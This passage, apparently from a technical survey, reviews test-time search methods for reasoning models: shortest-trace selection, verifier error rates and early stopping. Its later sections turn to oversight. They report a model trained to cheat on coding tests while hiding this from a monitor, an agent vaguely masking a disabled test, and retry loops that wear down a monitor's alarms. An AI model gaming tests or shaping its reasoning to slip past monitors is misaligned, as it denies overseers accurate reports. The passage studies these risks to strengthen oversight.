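3. Return the most common answer among those m traces.
4. If answers tie, return the one with the shortest trace.

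Suppose five traces would take 6,000, 8,000, 9,000, 12,000 and 20,000 tokens. Majority voting requires all 55,000 tokens and can't finish until the longest trace does. With m = 3, the program stops the two unfinished traces at 9,000 tokens each, for a total of 41,000. With m = 1, it stops the other four at 6,000 each, for a total of 30,000.

Hassid and colleagues sampled 20 traces per question from four reasoning models to test whether shorter traces are better. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. R1-32B is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

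| Model | Longest trace | Random trace | Shortest trace | Tokens, random | Tokens, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 28.9% | 47.7% | 63.4% | 12,270 | 7,083 |
| R1-32B | 37.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% | 11,218 | 5,791 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7% | 68.9% | 71.1% | 14,685 | 10,109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.9% | 78.2% | 83.3% | 18,954 | 12,750 |

For every model, the longest trace did much worse than a random one. The advantage of the shortest trace varied more between models, and for QwQ-32B it was two problems in 90. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the shortest trace scored between 0.4 points lower and 4.0 points higher than a random one.

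With few samples, short-1@k beat majority voting, but with more samples voting overtook it for three of the four models. Short-1@k used up to 40% fewer tokens than voting to reach the same accuracy. Short-3@k beat voting in nearly all settings and took up to 33% less time.

*First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) proposed the simplest version, also in May 2025. The method runs n samples and returns the first one to write its end marker. The table compares it with majority voting, using four samples for each. The AIME columns combine 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

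| Model | GPQA, vote | GPQA, first finish | AIME, vote | AIME, first finish | Tokens, vote | Tokens, first finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 74.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 42,200 | 31,100 |
| R1-32B | 62.1% | 62.6% | 67.3% | 66.6% | 45,800 | 31,300 |
| QwQ-32B | 64.7% | 65.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% | 59,700 | 47,200 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 67.7% | 67.2% | 81.7% | 76.7% | 58,800 | 44,800 |
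| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.0% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 10,800 | 5,500 |

These figures don't support the claim by Agarwal and colleagues that First Finish Search matches or improves on the other methods in all settings. It saved 21% to 32% of the tokens with the four reasoning models, but DeepSeek-R1 was the only model with which it was clearly more accurate than voting on AIME. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, did worse with it than with voting on both GPQA and AIME.

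### Hard questions produce long traces

Models write more when a question is hard. Hassid and colleagues sorted questions into thirds by how often each model solved them, and LN-Super-49B averaged 5,700 tokens on the easiest third and 16,600 on the hardest. Short traces would therefore be right more often overall even if length made no difference on any single question.

For example, suppose a model solves one question 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, whatever the length of the trace. It writes seven short traces and one long one for the first question, and one short trace and seven long ones for the second. Across both questions, its short traces are right 82.5% of the time and its long ones 37.5%, but picking the shortest trace for each question would not improve accuracy.

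Some of the evidence in *First Finish Search* has this problem. Agarwal and colleagues pooled traces from different questions, then fitted one normal curve to the lengths of the correct traces and another to the lengths of the incorrect ones. From these curves they calculated that the shortest possible trace from R1-32B has a 92% chance of being correct. They set the length to zero, so the 92% applies to a trace with no tokens. This is the same mistake as preferring an empty translation, and it shows that such curves are a poor guide to extremely short traces.

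Comparing traces for the same question avoids the confusion, and shorter traces still mostly do better. In Hassid and colleagues' main comparison, the shortest, random and longest traces all answer the same questions. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated the average lengths of correct and incorrect solutions to each question, then combined the results across questions. Correct solutions were shorter on average for all six models on all four problem sets.

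In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from ten models. They subtracted each question's average length and accuracy from the values for its individual traces, then measured the correlation between the two sets of differences. For most models, shorter traces were right more often. In mathematics, this pattern was clearest on hard questions, while results on easier ones were mixed.

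On the hardest third of GPQA questions, however, the correct traces in Hassid and colleagues' data were as long as the incorrect ones or slightly longer. For QwQ-32B, correct traces averaged 11,100 tokens and incorrect ones 10,600.

### Why shorter traces are more often right

Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, argue that reasoning models have a conventional regime, in which their reasoning is concise and confident, and an overthinking regime, in which it is long and uncertain. The shortest of several traces is more likely to come from the conventional regime.

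Their explanation starts with how models are trained. Common reinforcement learning methods divide a trace's reward by its length, so a penalty of −1 for a wrong answer comes to −0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 over 10,000. A model that can tell when its reasoning is likely to fail could therefore learn to reduce the penalty per token by writing more.

Dinardi and colleagues tested the rule with five samples per problem on 400 AIME problems and a set of programming tasks. On AIME, choosing the shortest solution raised accuracy from 85.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek-R1, from 81.0% to 85.2% for Grok-3-mini and from 89.5% to 92.5% for Qwen3-32B. Majority voting did at most one point better. The rule can also choose among programs, which majority voting cannot, but it changed accuracy on the programming tasks by only +2.7, −0.3 and +0.9 points.

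Evidence for two regimes comes from counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait". Of two correct solutions to the same problem, the longer one had more of these words per 100 words in 58% to 68% of cases. The count also rose with length up to the most common solution length, where the trend changed. This fits the two-regime account but doesn't establish it. The word list includes "if" and "suppose", which are ordinary words in a proof, and a gradual shift in how models write could produce a similar change in the trend.

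Other findings point more directly to failed attempts. Zeng and colleagues repeatedly added "Wait" or "Alternatively" after models' answers to make them continue reasoning. In every case, fewer than 10% of wrong answers became right, and two of the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) likewise finds that models often reach the right answer and then change it as they continue reasoning.

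Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of its steps and mark the abandoned ones. The share of abandoned steps predicted errors more consistently than length did. Picking the trace with the lowest share from 64 samples also improved accuracy more than picking the shortest, by up to 10% on AIME. When they deleted failed branches from incorrect traces and let the model continue, it got substantially more answers right. Length therefore seems to be partly a proxy for failed attempts, and it would be misleading when a trace is long because the problem requires many steps.

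### Models that do better with longer traces

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Agarwal et al.), which found no gain from wider beams, revisits the question with newer models. It classes a trace as short or long relative to the model's median length, and a problem as easy or hard relative to the median difficulty. The table gives the share of traces that were correct.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
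|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| R1-32B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Short traces were right more often than long ones on easy problems, but this did not always hold on hard problems, where long traces were right twice as often with Qwen3-32B and slightly more often with GPT-OSS-120B.

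To limit the confusion between length and difficulty, they kept only problems with both short and long traces. Some confusion remains, because both questions in the worked example above would pass that filter. It favours short traces, so Qwen3-32B's result is stronger evidence for long reasoning than it looks. The opposite result for Qwen3-235B is weaker evidence, because the model's low output limit probably cut off many long traces before they gave an answer.

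Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between models to training. They link the preference for short traces to the GRPO training method, and note that Qwen3 was trained with a different one, GSPO. But Dinardi and colleagues list GSPO among the methods that reward long wrong answers, so the two explanations conflict.

The two papers also report different results for Qwen3-32B itself. Choosing the shortest of five traces helped the model in Dinardi and colleagues' test. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, choosing the first of eight traces to finish gave the right answer on 40.0% of AIME 2024 problems, while a majority vote did so on 90.0%. Different problems and settings may explain part of the difference between the papers, since most of the 400 AIME problems in Dinardi and colleagues' test came from earlier years.

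Another possible cause is that Qwen3-32B produced a separate group of traces that stopped before doing the necessary work. The first trace to finish averaged 3,500 tokens, 69% below the model's average of 11,200. This is a larger gap than in Hassid and colleagues' mathematics tests, where even the shortest of 20 traces was only 31% to 48% shorter than a random one. If 8% of a model's samples stop early in this way, at least one appears among eight samples 49% of the time, and the length rule then returns it, whereas a majority vote would hardly be affected.

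Studies of a range of lengths also find that very short traces do badly. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500. For each question, it measured how much longer or shorter each trace was than the average correct one. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near that average and fell for both shorter and longer traces. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. Part of the peak may come from the method, since correct traces necessarily average zero on this scale.

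*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports a similar limit on AIME problems. Discarding traces longer than 10,000 to 12,000 words improved accuracy, but a cutoff of 5,000 words lowered it sharply, and a cutoff of 2,000 lowered it further.

### A task that needs one long chain

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task on which many short chains cannot replace one long chain without much more computation. The model receives a list of connections between numbered points, in random order. It must decide which of two target points has a route to a given starting point, where exactly one always does.

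In the simplest version, the points form two separate paths of equal length. Mirtaheri and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of look-ups, each of which reveals one point's neighbours. If each path has L connections, L − 1 look-ups are always enough to find the answer, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the answer is no better than a coin toss. For L = 20, a chain of 19 look-ups is always right and a chain of nine is right half the time. A majority vote over any number of nine-step chains is no more accurate than a single one, because none of them contains any information about the answer.

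A harder version, the bridge graph, has a series of junctions. A short route and a long route connect each junction to the next, and in the experiments there were also dead ends. The model cannot tell from a junction which way is best. A small model trained to write only the shortest route therefore has to guess, and with d levels its chance of success is:

1 / (3 × 4^(d − 1))

With five levels, a sampled short chain has a 1 in 768 chance of being right. It takes about 530 samples to have an even chance that at least one is right, and each extra level multiplies that number by four. A second small model, trained to write out a full search including its wrong turns, solved the five-level task with a single chain. On this task, the number of short chains needed to match one long chain therefore grows exponentially with the number of levels.

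Larger models showed the same pattern on a two-level graph. Qwen3-32B and two other 32-billion-parameter models needed chains of roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, and voting over more chains did not help when they were shorter. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once chains were long enough, sampling more of them became a better use of computation than making them longer.

These experiments limited how much a model could write, whereas short-m@k chooses among traces that ended on their own. If a model adjusts its length to the problem, even its shortest trace may contain every necessary step. The graph task shows what happens when necessary steps are missing, and the paper limits its claim to problems of this kind.

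### Models prefer their own later answers

A developer could ask the model which of its answers to trust instead of counting tokens. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found that this method strongly favours the answer with more reasoning behind it. They recorded Qwen3-8B's answer at a point in its reasoning where it was already confident, and again at the end. When the two answers differed, they asked the model to choose between them, leaving the answers unlabelled and balancing their order.

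When the earlier and final answers disagreed, the model chose the final one 97.7% of the time on MuSR, a set of narrative puzzles, and 95.1% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it 0.0% of the time on MuSR and 6.7% on MMLU-Pro. The samples are small, with 43 disagreements on MuSR. Shen and Yao's percentages imply that only the earlier answer was right in 18 of these and only the final answer in 16, so accuracy did not justify the preference on MuSR.

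A panel of three other models behaved similarly, choosing the final answer in 93.0% and 91.8% of disagreements when shown the complete reasoning for both answers. When the panel saw summaries of about equal length instead, these rates fell to 69.8% and 61.7%, which suggests that the amount of text influenced its choice. But with summaries, the panel chose correctly only slightly more often on MuSR and less often on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because the summaries left out useful detail. Having new models solve the question without seeing either answer worked better.

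### When a length rule is safe

Choosing the shortest trace is best-of-n with brevity as the score, so when n is small it seldom returns a very rare output, unlike exact search in translation. If a model stops at once in one sample out of 1,000, the shortest of four traces is empty 0.4% of the time, but the shortest of 1,000 is empty 63% of the time. With a large n, choosing the shortest trace can therefore fail in the same way as exact search in translation. Hassid and colleagues' results show a slight sign of this, with QwQ-32B becoming a little less accurate under short-1@k as k grew.

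Whether the model tends to stop too early or too late also matters. The translation systems gave too much probability to stopping early, while many reasoning models tend to continue too long. Choosing the shortest chain is therefore reasonable when the model rarely stops too soon and the number of samples is small. Voting among the three shortest adds some protection. In the example where 8% of traces stop too soon, the shortest of eight traces is one of them 49% of the time, but they make up a majority of the three shortest only 13% of the time.

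Before relying on the rule, a developer should sample several traces per question on a set with known answers, then compare the accuracy of the shortest trace with that of a random trace and a majority vote. Comparing the shorter half of the traces with the longer half is not enough, because DeepSeek-Chat's short traces beat its long ones in Agarwal and colleagues' table, yet its first trace to finish got 26.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3% for a majority vote. Hard questions need to be scored separately, because gains on easy questions can hide losses on hard ones. The test also has to use the same model, type of task and number of samples as the final system, as the conflicting results for Qwen3-32B show.

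## Correct answers with missing or faulty reasoning, and what that means for oversight

Most of the experiments described so far counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. That is enough for readers who only want the answer, but those who use the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer, or to see what a model is doing, also need the written steps to support it. A reader can check those steps even if a search chose the trace or cut it short, but can't tell from one trace how the model usually reasons, how many other attempts failed, or what the model would have written next.

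### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators read solutions step by step. A solution was a false positive if it reached the right answer but contained a skipped step, a logical error, a miscalculation or a misunderstood concept. Annotators could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer, which left room for judgement. One false positive gives ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but its final answer of 3 was still right because the problem required only the whole-number part.

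The study compared four search methods. Best-of-n and weighted best-of-n chose among complete solutions that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B wrote for 90 AIME problems. Diverse verifier tree search and Monte Carlo tree search used a PRM to guide smaller models on 100 MATH problems. When a weighted vote chose the answer, the annotators read the highest-scored solution with that answer.

With all four methods, accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether a program checked the answers or people checked the reasoning. But accuracy was always lower when people checked, so more sampling did not remove the false positives. Automatic marking can therefore overstate the benefit of sampling. For example, if one right answer in five is a false positive regardless of the number of samples, then when automatically measured accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, the share of problems with a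 right answer and sound reasoning rises only from 32% to 40%.

Checking by hand lowered coverage more than best-of-n accuracy. On AIME, coverage was far higher than best-of-n accuracy under automatic marking, and checking by hand narrowed the gap. Lucky guesses may be part of the reason, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 256 times would get the right answer at least once on 23% of problems.

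False positives were more common on harder problem sets. They were also more common with general-purpose Llama models than with models specialised in mathematics. Even a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower false positive rate than Llama-3.1-70B, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

In one case, Llama-3.1-70B wrote seven steps describing what to calculate, did none of the calculations, and then gave the correct answer, 245. The problem involves the number 2022, which suggests that it comes from that year's competition, so the model may have memorised the answer. If so, the seven steps don't show how the model got it.

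The study did not include models that write long reasoning traces, so its rates may not apply to them.

### Process reward models that tolerate flawed steps

A PRM scores every step, so it should be able to reject a solution that has a right answer but at least one wrong step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, tested PRMs on such solutions. The table shows how often each PRM located the error. It leaves out GSM8K, which supplied only seven cases, and the last column pools the remaining 514 cases.

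| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 12.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 14% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 26.6% | 14.3% | 13.1% | 16% |
| Qwen 7B, human labels | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% | 66% |

The last two are the Qwen team's improved PRMs. Even the best PRM missed about a third of the errors. A PRM that missed an error did not necessarily accept the solution, because it may have flagged the wrong step. This probably happened often with Skywork-PRM-7B, which also flagged errors in about two thirds of the fully correct OlympiadBench solutions.

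Training labels explain part of this tolerance. Automatic labels often count a step as correct if any of eight completions from it reaches the right answer. If the model recovers from a mistake one time in five, there is an 83% chance that at least one completion succeeds and the mistaken step is labeled correct. For its improved PRMs, the Qwen team kept a training solution only if a language model judge agreed with these labels about where the error was.

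Developers can also miss the problem if they evaluate PRMs only by best-of-n accuracy. The Qwen team trained several PRMs from the same model on different labels. The one trained on the team's automatic labels had the highest average accuracy when choosing among eight solutions, at 65.9%, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. But on a test of finding the first error, the PRM trained on automatic labels scored 40.1 out of 100, while the one trained on human labels scored 56.5. The gap in best-of-n accuracy is small, but a developer who relied on it would have chosen the PRM that was much worse at finding errors.

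Some PRMs also rely heavily on the final answer. Four of the PRMs tested, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM-7B, each gave more than 40% of solutions their lowest score at the final step, which usually contains the answer. If a search uses one of these PRMs and ranks solutions by their lowest step score, the ranking often depends on the answer rather than the argument.

Even a good PRM can overlook a missing step. *R-PRM* (2025) describes a solution that should check numbers in ascending order but goes on to 23 without checking 19. Two PRMs, one of them Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, scored the step after the omission at 0.99 and 0.86. The paper's own verifier, which writes an analysis before scoring, redid the missing check and scored the step at 0.05. This single example doesn't show how often either kind of verifier misses an omission.

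### Reasoning cut short by a stopping rule

A developer can also save computation by ending a single trace early and making the model answer at once. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, propose a rule that works as follows:

1. At each transition in the trace, such as the word "Wait", prompt the model for a final answer.
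2. Calculate the average probability of that answer's tokens, which serves as the model's confidence.
3. Stop if the confidence is above a threshold.
4. Otherwise, call the transition unstable if twice the current confidence minus the previous one is below 0.55.
5. Add up the unstable transitions so far, with more weight on early ones, and stop if the total passes a limit.

If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, the result in the fourth step is 0.4, so the transition is unstable. The rule therefore stops both traces that seem to have found the answer and traces that seem to be making no progress. Hosseini and colleagues report that the rule used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full-length reasoning, but it does not check whether the steps written so far support the answer.

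In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten stopping methods, including this one, on five models and eight benchmarks. They recorded one full trace per question and replayed it to every method, which makes the comparison fair. Each method chose where to cut the trace, and the model then answered from the part that remained.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then scored from 10 to 100 how well the remaining reasoning supported the answer, for four of the models and four of the methods. The table shows the results for DEER on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. DEER stops the reasoning when the model is confident enough in a trial answer. The support scores cover only correct answers.

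| Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, cut by DEER | Support, full trace | Support, cut by DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.0% | 52.8% | 88.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 42.4% | 37.0% | 90.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.0% | 44.5% | 93.8 | 86.6 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 36.5% | 66.8 | 62.9 |

Shortening gpt-oss-20b's traces slightly raised accuracy but weakened the written support for its answers, which someone measuring only accuracy would have missed. Across the four methods, four models and four benchmarks, correct answers had weaker support than with full traces in 63 of 64 comparisons.

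Some loss of support is expected, since a shortened trace contains nothing that the full one lacks, so the size of the loss is more informative. It ranged from 9.8 to 73.0 points on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Models can often pick the right option there with little reasoning, which may be why answers stayed correct even when so much of their support disappeared.

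Full traces have the same faults, so early stopping is not the only cause, and letting every trace run to its end would not eliminate them. Of the full traces that scored below 50, 36.1% did not derive the answer sufficiently, and 49.0% contradicted it. For DEER, the shares were 38.8% and 54.4%. TERMINATOR, which uses a trained model to predict when to stop, had a much higher share of insufficient derivations, at 71.7%. These percentages cover only low-scoring traces, including those with wrong answers, so they don't show how common low scores were.

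The scores also depend on one automated judge, and the questions answered correctly before cutting may differ from those answered correctly afterward. Some models keep reasoning after the cut. With Qwen3.5-4B, nearly half of the answers forced early in a trace contained signs of this, such as the word "wait". Part of the missing support may therefore be in the answer, where a monitor that reads only the designated reasoning would not find it.

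### The score of a selected trace

The trace that wins a best-of-n search is usually better than average, but the verifier has usually also scored it too high. Suppose a verifier's score is the trace's quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Quality averages 0.70 and the error averages zero. For a trace picked at random, the average score and average quality are both 0.70. For the best-scored of 16 traces, the average score is 0.82 but the average quality is only 0.76.

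Someone who sees the score next to the returned trace will therefore tend to trust the trace too much. Gao and colleagues measured such a gap between score and quality for reward models on general instructions. For reasoning traces, the size of the gap is inferred here, and it depends on how much of the variation in scores is error. In this example, a developer could correct for the gap by moving every score halfway towards the average.

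A second verifier that wasn't used to select the answer can score it more fairly, but it may share the first verifier's weaknesses, as Kovacs and colleagues found with translation metrics.

### The error rate of a verifier that selects

A verifier's error rate usually comes from a test in which it judges one solution at a time. That rate no longer applies when a search keeps producing candidates until one passes. If a verifier passes 10% of flawed solutions, and a search gives it 16 flawed solutions with independent errors, the probability that at least one passes is:

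1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81

Real candidates often share mistakes, which the verifier will probably treat alike, so the true figure usually lies somewhere between 10% and 81%.

The effect on what users see also depends on how many questions the model can solve. Suppose the model can solve half of the questions, and half of its solutions to those are sound. All of its solutions to the other questions are flawed. The verifier passes 90% of sound solutions and 10% of flawed ones, and the system returns a solution that passed, or no answer if none did.

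| Samples per question | Questions with an answer | Answers with a flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 16 | 91% | 50% |

The verifier blocks most single attempts at the unsolvable questions, but with 16 samples per question, most of those questions also get an answer. The share of flawed answers therefore doubles, even though the verifier has not changed.

The figures in this example are invented, but there is evidence of the same effect in programming. Wang and colleagues cite Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, who found that with flawed verifiers, true accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, because more faulty programs passed. We can still only infer how much PRM error rates rise in ordinary use. If every miss by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B counted as a pass, and its errors were independent, there would be an 81% chance that at least one of four flawed solutions passed.

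The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that looks for harmful behaviour. Suppose an AI agent plans to delete records without permission, and a monitor reads the agent's reasoning and blocks the plan. If the system asks the agent to try again after every alarm, the monitor ends up selecting the plan whose reasoning looks least alarming. No experiment described here measures this effect, but the possibility is a reason to have a person review repeated alarms instead of letting the system retry.

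### Short reasoning and what a monitor needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. That evidence often includes reasoning traces. A trace can contain everything needed for a correct answer and still leave out what a monitor needs. For example, an agent repairing a program might consider switching off a test that keeps failing. If it writes in its trace only that it will "update the settings", that may be enough for it to finish the job, but a monitor would not learn why it is changing them.

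Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to reach correct answers with shorter reasoning. Another model then rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings. After 200 training steps, it had fallen modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond (8%), from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME (6%) and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro (2%).

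They then trained the model to write traces that reveal more about its output. For each question, the model writes several traces and outputs, and the reward for each trace is:

[log P(output | its own trace) − log(average P(output | each trace))] / output length

A trace receives no reward if the output would have been just as likely after any of the other traces. On GPQA Diamond, this training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the monitorability and kept 73% of the reduction.

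In this experiment, rewarding only longer traces was also competitive, so some of the recovery may have come from length. Length alone helped much less with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating solutions at first, 37.4% after training with the new reward, and 3.9% after training that rewarded only length. Both kinds of training produced traces of about the same length, so a longer trace does not necessarily include the information needed to detect cheating.

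All of these losses in monitorability came from training, and Anwar and colleagues did not test search. Choosing the shortest of several traces may also reduce monitorability, because it favours reasoning that leaves things out. The effect is probably weaker than that of training, because selecting among n samples can make a trace at most n times as likely as before.

Search also has to choose from what models write, and that text may be getting less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers also expect reasoning traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. According to a Chinese news report,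 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### How search can help oversight

Selection can also favour better reasoning. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) argues that step scores can expose a mistake behind an answer that is correct by coincidence and steer a model towards coherent solutions.

How well this works depends on the PRM. Wang and colleagues' tree searches did not remove false positives, but they used a Skywork PRM, apparently the one that located only 16% of such errors in the Qwen team's test. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located 66% and passed 79% to 88% of the fully correct solutions in the same three problem sets. A search guided by this PRM might well return fewer false positives, although neither paper tested this.

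Reasoning models can also check reasoning. In the Qwen team's test of finding the first error, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 61.9. Both models are old, so these scores probably understate what a current model could do. A developer could run a slow checker like this on the one returned trace, even if running it at every step of a search would take too much compute.

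Search also produces evidence that a single sample cannot provide. If a developer stores all the candidates with their scores, reviewers can see whether the returned trace is typical, how many candidates reached a different answer, and what the verifier rejected. If reviewers check a random sample of the *returned* traces by hand, they can also measure the verifier's error rate in actual use.

These records can improve the selection. In the earlier example with 16 samples, about eight candidates pass on a typical solvable question, but fewer than two pass on an unsolvable one. If the system answers only when at least four candidates pass, it still answers 99% of the solvable questions but only 7% of the unsolvable ones. The share of answers with a flawed solution falls from 50% to 16%. As before, this assumes that errors are independent, and it would not catch a mistake that most of the candidates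 share.

Rejected candidates are easiest to inspect in best-of-n, because each one is a complete trace. Beam search and early stopping mostly leave fragments, and a reviewer often cannot tell whether a discarded fragment would have led to the right answer.
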